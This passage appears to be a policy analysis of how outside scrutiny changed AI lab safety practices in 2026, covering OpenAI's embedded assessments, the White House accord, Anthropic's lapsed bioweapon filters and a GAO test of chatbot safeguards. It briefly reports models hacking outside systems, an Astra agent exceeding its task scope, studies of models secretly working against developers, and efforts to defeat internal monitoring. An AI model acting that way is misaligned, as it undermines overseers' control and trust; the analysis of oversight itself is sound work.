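After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had allowed a similar test in March, before the summer's incidents.

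On 16 November OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

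Apollo negotiated some useful protections with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these terms.

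The assessments are a real advance on six days, but they are still weaker than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

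OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The one-page accord has four parts. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it too. An independent board committee is to receive the results and make sure someone fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's wording.

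The accord leaves nearly everything else open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company could meet the third part with a short review by a friendly firm. OpenAI has gone well beyond that, so the accord cannot explain the scale of what OpenAI agreed to.

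The accord cannot explain the origin of the plan either, because Altman made his promise on 12 September, 17 days earlier, to match one from Anthropic. The AI Office had sent its safety questions in late August, including one about how much access developers give outside evaluators. Early that month, the White House had also called the main companies to a meeting about rules for frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. California's lawsuit came too late to be the origin, because Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, three days before the state sued. The state's September subpoena might have had some influence.

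Close observers disagree about the cause. Mowshowitz wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, while ITPro said political pressure had forced it to act.

### Money, authority and safeguards

There is less evidence on the other signs of lasting change. The best figure on spending is Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in one week in July, which is too short a period to show a trend. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the share was about 12% for work done by AI itself, and that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative.

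*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Since then, OpenAI has given staff a way to stop training runs. ITPro also reports that the company decided not to release an Astra model because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Holding back a finished model costs a company money, so this decision is better evidence of change than a new policy. But it is a single decision, made while regulators, prosecutors and journalists were watching.

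Anthropic's August report described a safeguard that failed without anyone choosing to drop it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, in 133 million conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models. The company found and disclosed the gap, which frameworks and outside reviews had not caught. A supervisor who asked for a monthly record of what each filter had blocked might have caught it.

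A government test gives a rough idea of how well safeguards work against determined users. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, tried to get help with planning an attack from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. All four platforms refused some requests or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The office agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance. Even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time.

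### Which changes supervision can take credit for

| Change | Date | Pressures at the time | Has it persisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the US institute | August 2024 | Government request, no legal duty | Yes, still voluntary |
| Frameworks that allow for rivals' conduct | February 2025 to February 2026 | Competition; the EU's and California's rules arriving | Spread from one of the three companies to all of them |
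| Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | October 2025 | Company policy; EU duties without fines; California's law signed a month earlier | Yes, through November 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework for California | December 2025 | Law due to take effect within weeks | Still a legal duty |
| Anthropic's regular risk reports | February 2026 | New company policy; California's law in force | Two reports so far |
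| OpenAI's monitoring of training runs | Described in October 2026 | June breach; Australian inquiry | Too early to tell |
| METR's 11-week study of Anthropic | August to October 2026 | Plan made earlier in the year; summer's incidents; planned stock listing | One study so far |
| Developers' answers to the AI Office | From August 2026 | Formal requests backed by fines | Further questions in November |
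| OpenAI's four outside assessors | November 2026 | Incidents; Anthropic's pledge; EU questions; subpoena; accord | Pilots only just agreed |

Public rules clearly produced two of these changes, Anthropic's California framework and the answers to the AI Office, neither of which would exist in its present form without a legal demand. Both are documents, and no outside party has shown that either changed a decision about a model.

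Supervision is probably part of the reason for OpenAI's assessments. The EU's Code already required the company to use outside evaluators before most major releases, and the AI Office had just asked about the evaluators' access. But the assessments also cover training and internal use, where the Code's rule on outside evaluators is weakest, and OpenAI attributes them to the accord. No official collects information under the accord or can respond to what an evaluator finds, so it is not supervision. If the accord was the main cause, the assessments came mostly from political pressure.

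Supervisors had less to do with Anthropic's outside reviews. The reviews began under the company's own policy, when no official could fine it, and McCandlish says Anthropic started the process behind METR's long study because it expected faster progress. Still, Anthropic may have been preparing for rules it could see coming, so a strict comparison of dates may understate the law's effect. American banks began to clean up their accounts two quarters before the tougher examiner was due, and Anthropic published its pilot report a month after California's governor signed the new law.

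The clauses about rivals are the clearest evidence that public rules have not made companies' safety commitments firmer. Anthropic added its own after California's law was in force. As far as anyone can tell, the law did not cause Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but it did not prevent the change either.

None of the changes yet counts as lasting in the sense used here, because scrutiny has grown throughout 2026. The US institute's continued testing comes closest, and the government has never had the power to require it.

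### Evidence that would settle more of this

The AI Office could ask OpenAI for the first dated proposal for embedded assessments and managers' messages about it. A draft from July would show that the EU's questions did not prompt the plan. If the first draft cites those questions or the Code, supervision deserves much more credit. A similar request to Anthropic would show whether California's law contributed to its risk reports.

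Officials could also compare the topics they asked about in August with one they apparently left out, the number of people working on risk. If companies improved on the topics in the questions but their safety teams stopped growing, that would suggest that the questions had an effect. Comparing the companies that received the questions with those that were excused would also be informative, but it would hardly be a fair test because the excused companies were already cooperating.

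Spending figures can mislead supervisors unless they cover several years and include totals as well as shares. Suppose a developer triples its computing power for research while safety's share falls from 6% to 3%. Safety work would have 50% more computing power than before but would have grown much more slowly than the research it is supposed to check.

To show who has authority over safety decisions, a company's record of stopped training runs and delayed launches should give the date, the person who decided, and the cost. Evaluators could publish a similar record of their access, listing days on site, requests refused, pages redacted, and who chose the employees they interviewed. Readers could then see whether OpenAI's assessors had less access in 2028 than in 2026.

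The Government Accountability Office's test would be the easiest to repeat. If investigators now succeed in 90% of attempts and better safeguards cut that to 60%, about 30 attempts in each round would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Each round would need equally skilled investigators, the same time limit, and scenarios kept secret from the companies. Another round a year or two after officials had turned to other subjects would show whether the safeguards had held up.
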